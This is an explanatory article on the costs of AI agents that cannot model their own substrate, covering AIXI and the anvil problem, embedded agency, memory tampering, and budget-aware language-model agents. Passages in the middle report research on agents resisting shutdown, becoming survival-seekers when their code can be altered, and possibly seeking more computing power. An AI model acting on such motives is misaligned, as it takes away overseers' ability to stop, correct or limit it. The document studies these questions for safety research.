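# Capability and competitiveness costs of agents that cannot model their own substrate

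## What it means for an agent not to model its own substrate

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them, usually in pursuit of a goal. A chess program is an agent inside its game. Software companies now sell agents that read a bug report, edit the code, run the tests and try again. An agent's substrate is the hardware, running process, memory and budget of computing time or money that together produce its decisions.

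Many agents also have a model of the world, an internal means of predicting what will happen next and what would happen if they acted differently. A self-model is the part of that world model that represents the agent itself, well enough to predict what events will do to it. A warehouse robot whose map shows its own position has a little of one. If it can also predict that driving off the loading dock would end its deliveries, it has more. An agent that lacks a self-model, in whole or in part, is self-ignorant. (To say that a program "knows" something means only that it holds the information in a form that can change its decisions.)

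An agent can have information about its hardware without having a self-model. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, imagines a predictive system running on a supercomputer in Mexico. The system has read news stories about an AI project on that supercomputer, so its world model includes the project, but not the fact that the project is the system itself. Without that fact, the system, which Byrnes calls self-unaware, cannot work out that a power cut in Mexico would stop its own calculations.

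### AIXI, an agent outside its world

The clearest case of self-ignorance is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No computer program can carry out the calculation that defines it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, describes AIXI as the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence.

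In each round, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Because its environment is unknown, AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. As percepts come in, environments that predicted them badly lose weight to those that predicted them well. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to a horizon that its designer sets, using the weights to average over all the environments.

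In one line, AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward under a simplicity-weighted mixture of computable environments, where a policy is a rule that turns any history of actions and percepts into a next action:

AIXI = the policy π that maximises Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

The sum runs over every computable environment ν. The weight w(ν) is roughly 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates ν, and V(π, ν) is the total reward that policy π can expect in ν. The formula has no separate term for exploration, but Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI still explores whenever finding something out should lead to more reward later.

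The dualism comes from ν. Each environment in the sum is a function that takes in the agent's actions and returns percepts, and nothing else passes between agent and environment. The policy π is outside all of them. Some environments in the sum contain computers, even very detailed ones, but none contains the machine that computes the sum. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from body, because no event in the environment can overwrite its fixed policy. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is simulating the player.

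Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the same picture to define a wider class. Their video-game player, Alexei, can treat himself as an unchanging atom, since he does not exist in the world he is thinking about. A second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than it, she consists of the same stuff, and it can alter her. A dualistic agent is one like Alexei, designed as if its reasoning took place outside the world it acts on. Emmy is an embedded agent, and so is every agent that anyone has actually built, whatever its design assumes. (The word can mislead. Hutter's own *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) describes AIXI as "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", but there it means only that the agent interacts with one.)

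Another reason AIXI cannot model itself is that it considers only computable hypotheses and is itself uncomputable. Hutter defined a version that a computer could run in principle, AIXItl, which limits the running time and length of the programs it considers. This does not help much because, as Rob Bensinger (2014) argues in *The Problem with AIXI*, AIXItl is too big to be one of those programs. Bensinger also considers an AIXI with a sensor trained on its own memory chips. It could learn to predict the sensor's readings perfectly. Like Byrnes's supercomputer, it would still not understand that its future choices depend on hardware that can change, but in AIXI's case this ignorance follows from its definition, which excludes any hypothesis in which its choices depend on a physical object.

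Much of the field makes the same assumption. Theorists of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, typically treat agent and environment as separate entities. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes this before proposing an agent that the environment simulates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) also calls a clean separation the usual assumption for a single learning agent. The assumption does little harm for a program that plays a board game, since no move on the board can damage the computer.

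The anvil problem is the worry that a dualistic agent may destroy its own hardware because it cannot represent that doing so would end its reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in a blog comment that AIXI and AIXItl would sooner or later drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens", since neither can represent an outside event changing its computations. Suppose AIXI controls a robot whose head contains the computer it runs on, and has never dropped anything heavy there. Some of its hypotheses predict a large reward after the drop and others predict little, but none describes the anvil destroying the computer that is evaluating them. If the possible reward is large enough, dropping the anvil could have the highest expected reward. Whether AIXI could learn from experience to avoid doing this is disputed.

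No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own weighting of environments. But this guarantee covers only the environments in that weighting, and in all of them the agent is separate from the environment, which cannot damage it. The guarantee doesn't establish how well an agent that doesn't model its own substrate would do in a world that can damage it.

### The pieces of self-knowledge

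AIXI lacks a self-model entirely. Agents that run on real computers tend to have some parts of one and lack others, so it helps to separate the things an agent might know about itself:

- how much of its budget is left (time, money, or text it may still read and write), and whether the task will fit into what remains;
- where its memory sits, and what could erase or alter it;
- how often it errs, on this kind of task and at this level of difficulty;
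- which process, on which machine, is running it;
- who can stop it, change it or retrain it, and by what means.

An agent can have any of these without the others. A taxi driver can read the fuel gauge all day without knowing how the engine works. Most people know roughly how often they forget a name but could not say where in the brain names are stored. In software the items are even easier to separate, because each can reach the agent by a different route, and an engineer can often open or close one route without changing the rest. The items also differ in how useful and how dangerous they are.

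### How a language-model agent is put together

Most agents now on sale are built around a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text that takes text in and produces more text. On its own, the model cannot open a file or send an email. The ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, does that. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, defines the harness as everything that is not the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts both as the agent. Its *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

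Anthropic's documentation gives an example of a harness and a model working together. A user asks for a security audit of some code, and the harness sends this request to the model. The model replies with text requesting a tool, which is a command the harness can run for it. In this case, the tool lists the project's dependencies. The harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model requests a second command, receives everything again with the new output at the end, and writes its report. The model itself retains nothing between these calls, so its apparent memory is text that the harness stores and resends.

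That text has to fit into the context window, the most text the model can take into account at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, each roughly a short word. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* likens it to working memory and gives its size as one million tokens for recent Claude models and 200,000 for older ones. A long job can exceed either limit. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary.

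The substrate of a language-model agent may lie in several places at once. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service with a permanent log of everything that has happened, a harness that calls the model, and a sandbox, which is an isolated environment where the model's commands run. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed command to the model, which can request a new sandbox. If the harness crashes, a replacement reads the log and continues from the last entry. The model does not need information about any of this. In an earlier version of the service, all three parts shared one container (a sealed package of software that runs as a unit), and a container failure lost the whole session. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes it as common for a harness to share a container with the agent's files. The same model can therefore be part of an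 agent that recovers from such failures or one that does not, and it may be unable to tell which unless somebody puts that information in its context window.

An agent that cannot model its own substrate may have a fact about it only when someone else's software supplies that fact in a line of text. For example, only two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, are automatically told how much room remains in the context window. Anthropic's servers insert a line giving the total at the start and another after each tool call, with, say, 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 left. For many of the newer Claude models, a developer can switch on an advisory countdown for a whole task, which Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes, but Claude Sonnet 5 does not support it.

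An agent can inspect its sandbox by running commands there, but if the model runs on a separate machine, those commands won't show the agent that machine. It can't read its error rate directly, so any estimate has to come from training or from watching its own results. Knowledge of who can stop or retrain it may be the easiest to acquire, since the text that models learn from includes many accounts of how companies train, update and withdraw them. An agent could easily understand retraining well in general and not know that its context window is nearly full. Unlike AIXI's definition, the design of a language model doesn't rule out a self-model, so gaps in its self-knowledge come from what its training and harness happen to leave out.

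### Why the ignorance might protect people

Some researchers have thought that this kind of ignorance could make an agent safer. To resist being switched off, an agent has to represent itself as something that can stop running, predict that stopping would cost it reward or leave its goal unmet, and then find an action that prevents it. An agent that lacks this self-representation cannot begin the rest of the reasoning. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues the converse, that agents that include their own vulnerability in their calculations will take unintended actions to protect themselves. Byrnes concludes that self-preservation, along with manipulation and deception, seems "completely out of the question" for a system that does not know it is a calculation running on physical hardware. Byrnes offered this as brainstorming, replaced it the same year with *Self-Supervised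 Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), and later added a note there about no longer being excited by the direction. The weaker claim that an agent ignorant of shutdown lacks one motive for resisting it still seems right. Such an agent may still do damage, since a robot that does not understand its off switch can crush the switch by accident, for much the same reason that it can drop an anvil on itself.

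Byrnes also expected a self-unaware system to be competitive with any other type of AI. But that system was an oracle, a program that answers questions while people do the acting, and Byrnes concedes in a footnote that a self-unaware agent would immediately start modelling itself. One commenter on the post doubted that anyone could build even the oracle, since a system that affects the world can often predict it better by knowing that it does. Both remarks suggest that self-ignorance makes a system less capable and may be hard to maintain, but neither includes an estimate of the loss. How much worse does a self-ignorant agent perform at real work, when it has to manage its computing budget, protect its memory and running process, and plan around its own mistakes? If it performs much worse, will companies competing to sell capable agents remove the ignorance, or can tools outside the agent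 make up for it?

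## What the theory of dualistic agents says is lost

*The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between Rob Bensinger, who criticises AIXI, and an invented character, Xia, who defends it. Xia first proposes pointing a sensor at AIXI's own memory chips, and argues that the problem is solved once the agent has learned how the states of its hardware correlate with its behaviour.

Bensinger replies that no amount of such data would change what AIXI expects from damage, because of how AIXI values a plan. To value dropping an anvil, AIXI has to predict its own later actions, and its formula assumes that each will be the best one given everything perceived so far. AIXI may well predict that the sensor will print gibberish once the anvil has landed, but it will still calculate as if something intact were going to read the gibberish, remember everything that came before, and respond as well as possible.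 Evidence can't correct this assumption because it only changes how much weight AIXI gives each hypothesis about the environment.

A person who has never had a head injury can infer that one would be bad by seeing what head injuries do to other people. According to Bensinger, AIXI can't make this inference even from an identical twin, because neither agent fits into the other's set of hypotheses. One commenter looked for a way around this by imagining several AIXItl machines in a room with mirrors, cameras and cables between them. If an anvil fell on one machine, the others would read garbage from its cable, and perhaps the simplest program that explained everything they saw would treat all the machines alike, including the observer. Another commenter had already objected that a twin's destruction doesn't interrupt the survivor's own percepts, so the survivor would see it as just another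 event, but nobody in the exchange had a proof.

### Whether experience would be enough

Hutter does not expect AIXI to drop an anvil on itself. Cole Wyeth, who has discussed the matter with Hutter, summarised his view in a comment under *The Problem with AIXI*. An agent with a camera sees the results of its own actions, much as a person writing a note sees their hand and the pen. AIXI would find patterns in these images and so build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its choices. Hutter has also argued that people believed for centuries that their minds were immaterial souls, and mostly got along fine.

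But people had pain as well as their beliefs to protect them. A critic of Hutter's argument pointed to people who can't feel pain. Some jump off roofs to impress their friends, and others walk on an injured foot until the sores turn septic and they lose the leg. These people know they have bodies, so their injuries are also evidence that a self-model isn't enough protection.

The obvious substitute is artificial pain, produced by sensors that cut the agent's reward as its body gets closer to harm. AIXI would not need any notion of its body for this to work, since it could learn to avoid the signal long before it had a good model of the cause. Xia proposes a cruder version, in which a human presses a punishment button whenever the agent lifts the anvil or wanders towards a volcano.

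Bensinger has several objections. The programmers can punish only the dangers they recognise. Small punishments near the edge of a cliff don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. AIXI may also notice that punishments arrive only when a hand is near the button, and try the cliff when the hand has gone. (Sensors built into the body would avoid this problem.) Some jobs also require getting close to danger. An agent that rescues mountain climbers, for example, can't stay away from cliffs. And a punishment big enough to stand in for the fear of death might dominate everything else the agent does, in which case the patch itself would make the agent less capable. Wyeth thinks that some reward of this kind would be wise, though a sufficiently capable agent might manage without it. Either way, engineers have to add this protection, as they do in deployed systems.

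Bensinger had also shown a draft to three AIXI researchers, who replied anonymously. One pointed out that any learner, whether or not it knows its own algorithm, may drop an anvil on itself before it has evidence that anvils are dangerous. A commenter who was a parent agreed, and added that only precautions and constant watching had kept their children from being maimed by that kind of mistake.

This is right about first mistakes, but Bensinger's complaint is about what happens later. More data helps an ignorant agent, but an agent with a bad starting assumption may keep making the same error however much it sees. Bensinger claims that AIXI's error about its own hardware is of this second kind. Bensinger's test for settling the matter is whether AIXI, starting without a conception of death, eventually arrives at one. If it does, the criticism is "very wrong".

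The same specialist gave a reason to think that AIXI could learn about at least some kinds of damage. Suppose that from step 718 a fault in the robot swaps two commands, so that choosing to stretch out the left arm stretches out the right one. A world with that fault is a computable environment, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses from the start. AIXI might be able to learn about much brain damage in the same way, provided that its history records the command it chose and not the one the damaged hardware carried out. AIXI's definition does not specify which command is recorded. Wyeth and Hutter argued for some time about whether AIXI could discover that its thinking is physical, until they noticed that they had made different assumptions about this.

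### Wyeth's modified AIXI

AIXI's definition specifies what it will do after any history it could have produced itself, but not after a history containing an action it would never have chosen. Researchers call this an off-policy history. One can arise when somebody pushes an electrode into the machine and the left arm goes up instead of the right. Wyeth calls this kind of physical interference, which makes the action carried out differ from the action chosen, action corruption.

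The ordinary way to fill the gap is to take the recorded history at face value, including the altered actions, and choose the best next action from there. Wyeth compares this to AIXI taking over a video game after watching a clumsy friend press silly buttons. The silly presses carry no information about the rules of the game. Similarly, if the record contains "left" and the camera recorded the left arm rising, every environment that links "left" to the left arm predicted correctly. No hypothesis gains or loses weight, so the agent learns nothing about its hardware from the surgery.

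Wyeth's alternative ignores the record of actions and keeps only the percepts. Say that at step 5 the agent chose "right", an electrode turned this into "left", and the camera saw the left arm rise. At step 6 the agent starts again from the beginning. It computes what AIXI would do at step 1 with no history, then what AIXI would do at step 2 given that action and the first percept, and so on:

a\*₁ = AIXI(no history), a\*₂ = AIXI(a\*₁, e₁), a\*₃ = AIXI(a\*₁, e₁, a\*₂, e₂), …

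Here e₁ is the first percept and a\*₁ the first recomputed action. The procedure gives a single answer because AIXI is deterministic once its designer has fixed a rule for breaking ties. At step 5 the recomputation gives "right". The agent now has a history in which it chose "right" and the left arm rose, so it gives less weight to environments that predicted the right arm would rise and more to those in which an electrode in that spot swaps the arms.

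After enough surgery, the agent has learned the physics of the interference, but it still can't represent its choices as something its hardware computes. It has learned only that certain physical events come between its choices and their effects. When nobody is tampering, the recomputed actions match what the body does, so the agent has no reason to conclude that its choices make no difference.

Wyeth proved a theorem about this agent. Let f be the rule of corruption, which gives the probability of each action being carried out when the agent chose some other one. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_f be the environment that results from making the corruption part of μ. Then

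V(modified AIXI under corruption f, μ) = V(AIXI, μ_f)

where V, as before, is expected total reward. The corrupted modified agent in the real world does exactly as well as an uncorrupted AIXI would do in a world that includes the corruption. The proof is short. The percepts determine the recomputed actions, and the remaining probabilities come from f and μ multiplied together, which gives the same product on both sides.

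An agent whose commands get scrambled half the time may still earn much less reward than one whose commands don't. The theorem rules out any further loss from treating the corruption as part of the outside world. The modified agent earns what AIXI would earn in a game with a faulty controller, and AIXI's hypotheses include that game if a computer program could generate the faults.

Wyeth argues, but does not prove, that the agent could also learn to avoid the anvil. Before the agent gets powerful limbs, engineers have to show it data about the outside world and tamper with its hardware without destroying it. The agent should then infer from these small interferences, which follow physical laws, that crushing the hardware would permanently corrupt its actions and might end all reward. An agent that comes across an anvil before anyone has safely tampered with it lacks this evidence. The argument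 also assumes that someone has built a very good approximation of AIXI. Wyeth estimates that recomputing the whole history multiplies the time the calculation needs to settle by roughly the number of steps so far. In addition, f can alter the agent's actions but not its memory of what it perceived.

### When dropping the anvil pays

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step and discounts the future by 0.9, so that a reward one step later counts for nine tenths as much. Carrying on is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Dropping the anvil pays 2, once. Let w be the weight the agent gives to "no reward ever after". With weight 1 − w life goes on as usual from the next step, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Dropping is therefore worth

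2 + 9(1 − w)

and this is more than 10 whenever w is below 1/9. The agent doesn't have to be at all confident that it would survive for ever in order to leave the anvil alone. A little over an eleven per cent chance of permanent loss is enough.

AIXI is unlikely to start anywhere near that figure. Bensinger argues that the simplest program that fits a lifetime of ordinary percepts will predict more of the same, and that a special ending takes extra bits that nothing in the agent's past justifies. In the example, suppose there are only two hypotheses and the one with the permanent loss is k bits longer. Then w = 1/(1 + 2^k), which equals 1/9 when k is 3. If k is 10, w starts at 1/1025, dropping the anvil is worth about 10.99, and the agent drops it.

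Suppose engineers safely tamper with the hardware before the agent encounters the anvil. Assume, generously, that the longer hypothesis covers both the small interferences and the permanent loss, and that it makes each session's results twice as probable as the shorter one does. For Wyeth's modified agent, each session then doubles the odds on the longer hypothesis. After seven sessions, w is 1/9 and the agent is indifferent. After the eighth, w is 1/5 and dropping the anvil is worth only 9.2, so the agent doesn't drop it. The ordinary extension goes through the same eight sessions but treats the altered actions as its own. Both hypotheses then predict the percepts equally well, so w remains at 1/1025 and the agent still drops the anvil.

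Even the unmodified AIXI has another possible source of w. Some programs in its mixture run for ever without producing the next percept, so the probabilities of all next percepts add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves as if the missing probability led to a permanent state with zero reward. This weakens the claim that AIXI cannot consider its own death. In the comments on his post, Bensinger replied that a program which halts represents the end of everything, including the agent, and not a world that continues without the agent. That distinction doesn't affect the decision about the anvil, since AIXI counts only its own reward, but it would matter for an agent whose goal concerned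 the state of the world after it had gone.

However, Martin and colleagues also found that experience can push this estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose an agent is unsure whether its world kills it with probability 0.1 at every step or is otherwise identical but safe. Each time the agent survives, the odds on the deadly world fall by a tenth, and after 22 steps they are about a tenth of what they were. Only the agent's death could count in favour of the deadly world, and the agent can't learn from that. Its estimate can stay high for things it has never tried, so an AIXI that has always kept away from cliffs may still predict that a jump would be fatal, while one that has had many narrow escapes becomes more confident that it is safe.

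The estimate also makes AIXI's behaviour depend on a constant added to every reward, which ought not to matter. In most reinforcement learning theory, such a shift doesn't change which policy is best, but AIXI's implicit reward for death stays at zero. Suppose we subtract 3 from each reward in the example, so that an ordinary step gives a reward of −2 and dropping the anvil gives −1. Carrying on is now worth −20, while dropping the anvil is worth −1 − 18(1 − w), which is higher for every possible w. The agent would drop the anvil even if it were certain to survive, and its preference for doing so would be stronger if it were certain to die. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are positive and seeks it when they are negative.

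Wyeth and Hutter have since questioned the interpretation. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they write that they know of no strong arguments that the shortfall tends to coincide with a chance of death. The shortfall may just be a defect in the predictors, in which case unmodified AIXI does have some w, but it has no dependable connection to anvils.

A high w would also give the agent a motive to resist being switched off, which a self-ignorant agent lacks. Ring and Orseau found in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* that once the environment can alter a reward-seeking agent's code, the agent comes to resemble one whose only task is to survive. So the evidence that solves the anvil problem may also remove the ignorance that was supposed to make the agent safe.

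### Agents that the environment computes

Wyeth's construction leaves AIXI outside its world and fixes the problems this causes. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) puts the agent inside the world in two stages. It first moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next version, and the environment determines what that version actually is. The paper then has the environment do the agent's computing as well, so that the agent is only a region of the world. In one example, the agent is a patch of cells in the Game of Life, a grid where simple rules turn cells on and off. The agent scores a point for every step in which a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Patterns that move in from outside can destroy the heart, so the best starting patch is the one that keeps it intact for longest.

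This framework can't give a general figure for how far AIXI falls short of the best embedded agent. For any agent whose code the environment contains, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that gives that agent no reward and gives every other agent a reward of 1 at each step. So no agent does at least as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments, and the size of any shortfall depends on which environments one expects to meet. Their definition also doesn't require the best agent to have a self-model. It selects whichever program scores highest, and that program deals with self-reference only as far as that helps in its environment. Wyeth and Hutter say the framework captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

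The loss does have a size for one kind of interference, tampering with the agent's memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring consider an environment that can rewrite what the agent remembers. They anticipated part of Wyeth's idea, that an agent can recompute its past actions and conclude that the record is false if any of them differ from it. But the environment can evade this check. For example, it can let the agent take a hundred steps, then erase the last fifty and change one observation where the cut was made. The remaining actions are all ones the agent would have taken, so it finds nothing wrong, and the environment can repeat this indefinitely.

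They also construct an environment that resets the agent's memory to the same state after each unrewarded step. The environment records the agent's action at step 2, and from then on gives a reward of 1 only for a different action. A deterministic agent such as AIXI always takes the same action in the same memory state, so it never receives a reward. An agent that ignores its memory and chooses between two actions with a coin flip receives an average reward of 0.5 per step. The environment is contrived, and random choice works there without any self-model. Still, the example shows that an agent that is optimal under AIXI's assumptions can do worse than random choice when the environment can change its memory.

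Later researchers have given AIXI-like agents a partial self-model and studied how it affects performance. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It learns to predict its own later actions, looks one step ahead, and picks the action with the highest expected reward given those predictions, whereas AIXI searches through every sequence of future actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI was meant to approximate AIXI without this exhaustive search, and that under suitable assumptions it eventually does as well as AIXI.

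The proof of that turned out to have a gap. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) repairs it by having the agent choose at random a small fraction of the time. This weakens the guarantee slightly, so that the agent's long-run performance comes within a small margin of the best possible. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues instead prove convergence results using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs which can themselves consult the device.

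In all these results, Self-AIXI catches up with AIXI but is not shown to earn more reward, partly because the theorems cover environments that can't damage the agent. Its self-model does reduce the planning it has to do, which would be a large benefit on a real computer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* classifies AIXI as a "decoupled" agent, one that assumes its policy and its environment are independent, and Wyeth and Hutter note that Self-AIXI makes the same assumption. Wyeth nonetheless expects Self-AIXI, with carefully chosen starting weights, to cope with embeddedness in practice. That seems plausible, because an agent that learns to predict its own behaviour could learn that it behaves badly when there is an electrode in its head.

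Without the independence assumption, an agent can lose guarantees that the dualistic version has. Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, which treats its actions and percepts as a single sequence to be explained by one set of rules. In one of the simplest possible environments, each percept copies the agent's last action, yet for some sequences of actions joint AIXI's predictor never fully learns to expect the copy. An adversary has to choose these sequences, and joint AIXI might never produce one itself, so this isn't evidence that the agent would do badly. Normalizing the probabilities so that they add up to one, a standard adjustment, restores learning in deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, an older design that uses reflective oracles to include agents like itself among its hypotheses. A randomized algorithm can approximate it ever more closely,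 but the design still assumes unlimited computing power.

That assumption also hides what a real agent might lose by failing to improve itself. Bensinger argues that AIXI would not upgrade its hardware intelligently, since it can't predict how a change to the hardware would change its reasoning. The anonymous specialist replied that a chip able to run AIXI needs no upgrade, and that AIXI could still learn to improve the rest of the robot. This answers the objection for AIXI, but not for an agent on a real computer, where more computation often means better choices. Orseau and Ring argue that neither AIXI nor AIXItl can predict, even in principle, that people will give it more efficient code. Wyeth has suggested, but not been able to prove, that an approximation of the modified agent might come to see its earlier, poorer choices as corrupted actions, notice that they became rarer when it had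 more computing power, and start to seek more of it.

AIXI's definition also ignores the time and resources that computation requires. Orseau and Ring observe that an actual agent built to this definition would compute forever and never act. In their own model, the environment determines how much computation the agent gets and keeps changing while the agent works out what to do.

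## Managing its own compute

An agent on a real computer, unlike AIXI, has to choose between thinking longer and acting now. To choose well, it needs facts about itself, such as how much time, money or text it has left and how much more the task will take.

### What a computation is worth

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a theory of this choice in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), metareasoning being reasoning about one's own reasoning. They treat a computation as one more action that the agent can take. It is worth something only because it may change what the agent does afterwards, and it costs something because time passes while the agent computes:

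value of a computation = expected improvement in the choice − cost of the time spent

Suppose an agent's best option so far is worth 5, and thinking longer uses compute worth 1 and has a 30 per cent chance of finding an option worth 9. The expected improvement is 0.3 × (9 − 5) = 1.2, which is more than the compute is worth, so the agent should keep thinking. If the chance is 15 per cent, the expected improvement is only 0.6, and the agent should act on the option it has. An agent that cannot see how much compute it is using would keep thinking even then, because it has nothing to weigh against the 0.6.

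If every further round of thought has the same 15 per cent chance of success, an agent that ignores the cost and continues until it succeeds needs 1/0.15, or about 6.7, rounds on average. It ends up with an average of 9 − 6.7 = 2.3, less than half of the 5 it could have had at the start. At 30 per cent, the same policy takes an average of 3.3 rounds and leaves the agent with 5.7. Ignoring the cost therefore does no harm at 30 per cent, but it does on tasks where more thought is unlikely to help. An agent that sets the cost too high also loses out. If it puts the cost at 2, it stops when the chance is 30 per cent and gives up an expected gain of 0.2.

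When an agent has a fixed budget, whether another step is worth taking depends on what else the agent could use that step for. Suppose an agent can run up to 100 searches on a single question, can't save any for later, and is judged only on its answer. It has no reason to leave searches unused while they might still help. If the same 100 searches have to cover ten questions, each search on the first question leaves one fewer for the other nine. An agent that reaches its limit before writing an answer may get no credit for its work.

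Calculating the value of every possible computation would itself take time, so Russell and Wefald used approximations, such as considering only one further computation at a time. Language-model agents don't usually make this calculation explicitly, but researchers can test whether their decisions to stop or continue roughly match its results.

### Showing the agent what it has left

The simplest remedy for an agent that can't see its budget is to add a line of text stating it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that answer questions by searching the web. The agents alternate between reasoning and using one of two tools. The search tool returns a list of results with short extracts, and the browsing tool returns the full text of one page. Each tool has its own limit on calls, and a run ends when the agent answers or exhausts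 either limit.

Budget Tracker adds a few lines after each tool result, showing how many calls have been used and how many remain for each tool. At the start of the run, it also gives brief advice on how to use the tools when the budget is large or small. The model gets no extra training.

Liu and colleagues tested the tracker on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025:

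| Setting | Limit per tool | Correct answers | Searches made | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| No tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Without the tracker, an agent allowed up to 100 searches made about 14 and then answered. According to Liu and colleagues, such agents stop because they conclude that their answer is good enough or that they are stuck, even though they have plenty of budget left and space in the context window. With the tracker, an agent limited to ten searches did about as well as the untracked agent limited to 100, and cost almost a third less.

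Comparing the agents at an equal limit of ten makes the tracker look less impressive, but I think it is more informative about what the tracker does. With the tracker, the agent spent 6.8 cents per question instead of 5.2, mostly because it opened nearly twice as many pages. It also got 2.5 more answers right per 100 questions, at about 64 cents for each extra correct answer. Raising the untracked agent's limit from 10 to 100 added 2.3 correct answers per 100 questions, at about two dollars each.

 

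Liu and colleagues also tested the tracker with three models on three sets of questions, and it raised accuracy in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of these gains are within the variation between runs, but it would be unlikely for all nine to be positive by chance.

A reminder without figures also helps a little. Whenever the agent proposed an answer, the software sent a reminder that it still had budget and should look at other sources, until the agent had declined to use a tool five times in a row. The agent without the tracker improved for a while and then levelled off, while the agent with the tracker kept improving. Because the tracker combines a count with advice, these experiments can't separate their effects.

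Liu and colleagues then built a larger harness around the same display, called BATS. The agent first separates the clues in a question that can suggest candidate answers from those that can only check one, since starting from the wrong clue can use up the budget. It keeps a tree of everything it has tried, including failures, so that it doesn't repeat a search. When it proposes an answer, a checking step tests it against each of the question's conditions. Depending on the result and the remaining budget, it accepts the answer, continues the same line of search or switches to another. Once a budget runs out, a language model picks the best of the checked answers. Liu and colleagues report that BATS was more accurate than competing methods, with fewer tool calls and at lower cost.

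### Estimating what the task will need

A harness can count exactly how much compute an agent has used and display the total. The agent still has to forecast how much more the task will need, because no log contains that figure.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of forecast in *BAGEN*. They recorded an agent's full run on a task with no budget. They then replayed the recording up to each step, added a summary of what the agent had used so far, and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Because it made the estimates after the run, the resources used to make them did not add to the usage it was predicting.

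The five models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B. They worked in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, with a limit of 2,500 tokens;
- Search-R1, questions that take several searches to answer, with a limit of 3,500 tokens;
- SWE-bench, bug reports from real software projects, with a limit of 160 turns;
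- a simulated warehouse, where the agent buys stock over 24 weeks and has to keep within limits on money, time and storage space.

For runs that succeeded, a range scored points only if it contained the true figure, and narrower ranges scored higher. If a run needed 1,000 more tokens, a range of 900 to 1,100 would score 0.8 out of 1. A range of 600 to 900 would score nothing because it doesn't include 1,000. A range of 500 to 1,600 would also score nothing, because its width of 1,100 tokens is greater than the true figure.

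The models were too optimistic in all twenty combinations of model and environment. At every stage of the run, estimates that missed were more often too low than too high. Within an environment, weaker models tended to be more optimistic than stronger ones. On runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget, and their forecasts became sharply more pessimistic only in the last fifth. The models had an exact summary of their spending throughout, so a lack of that information can't explain these errors.

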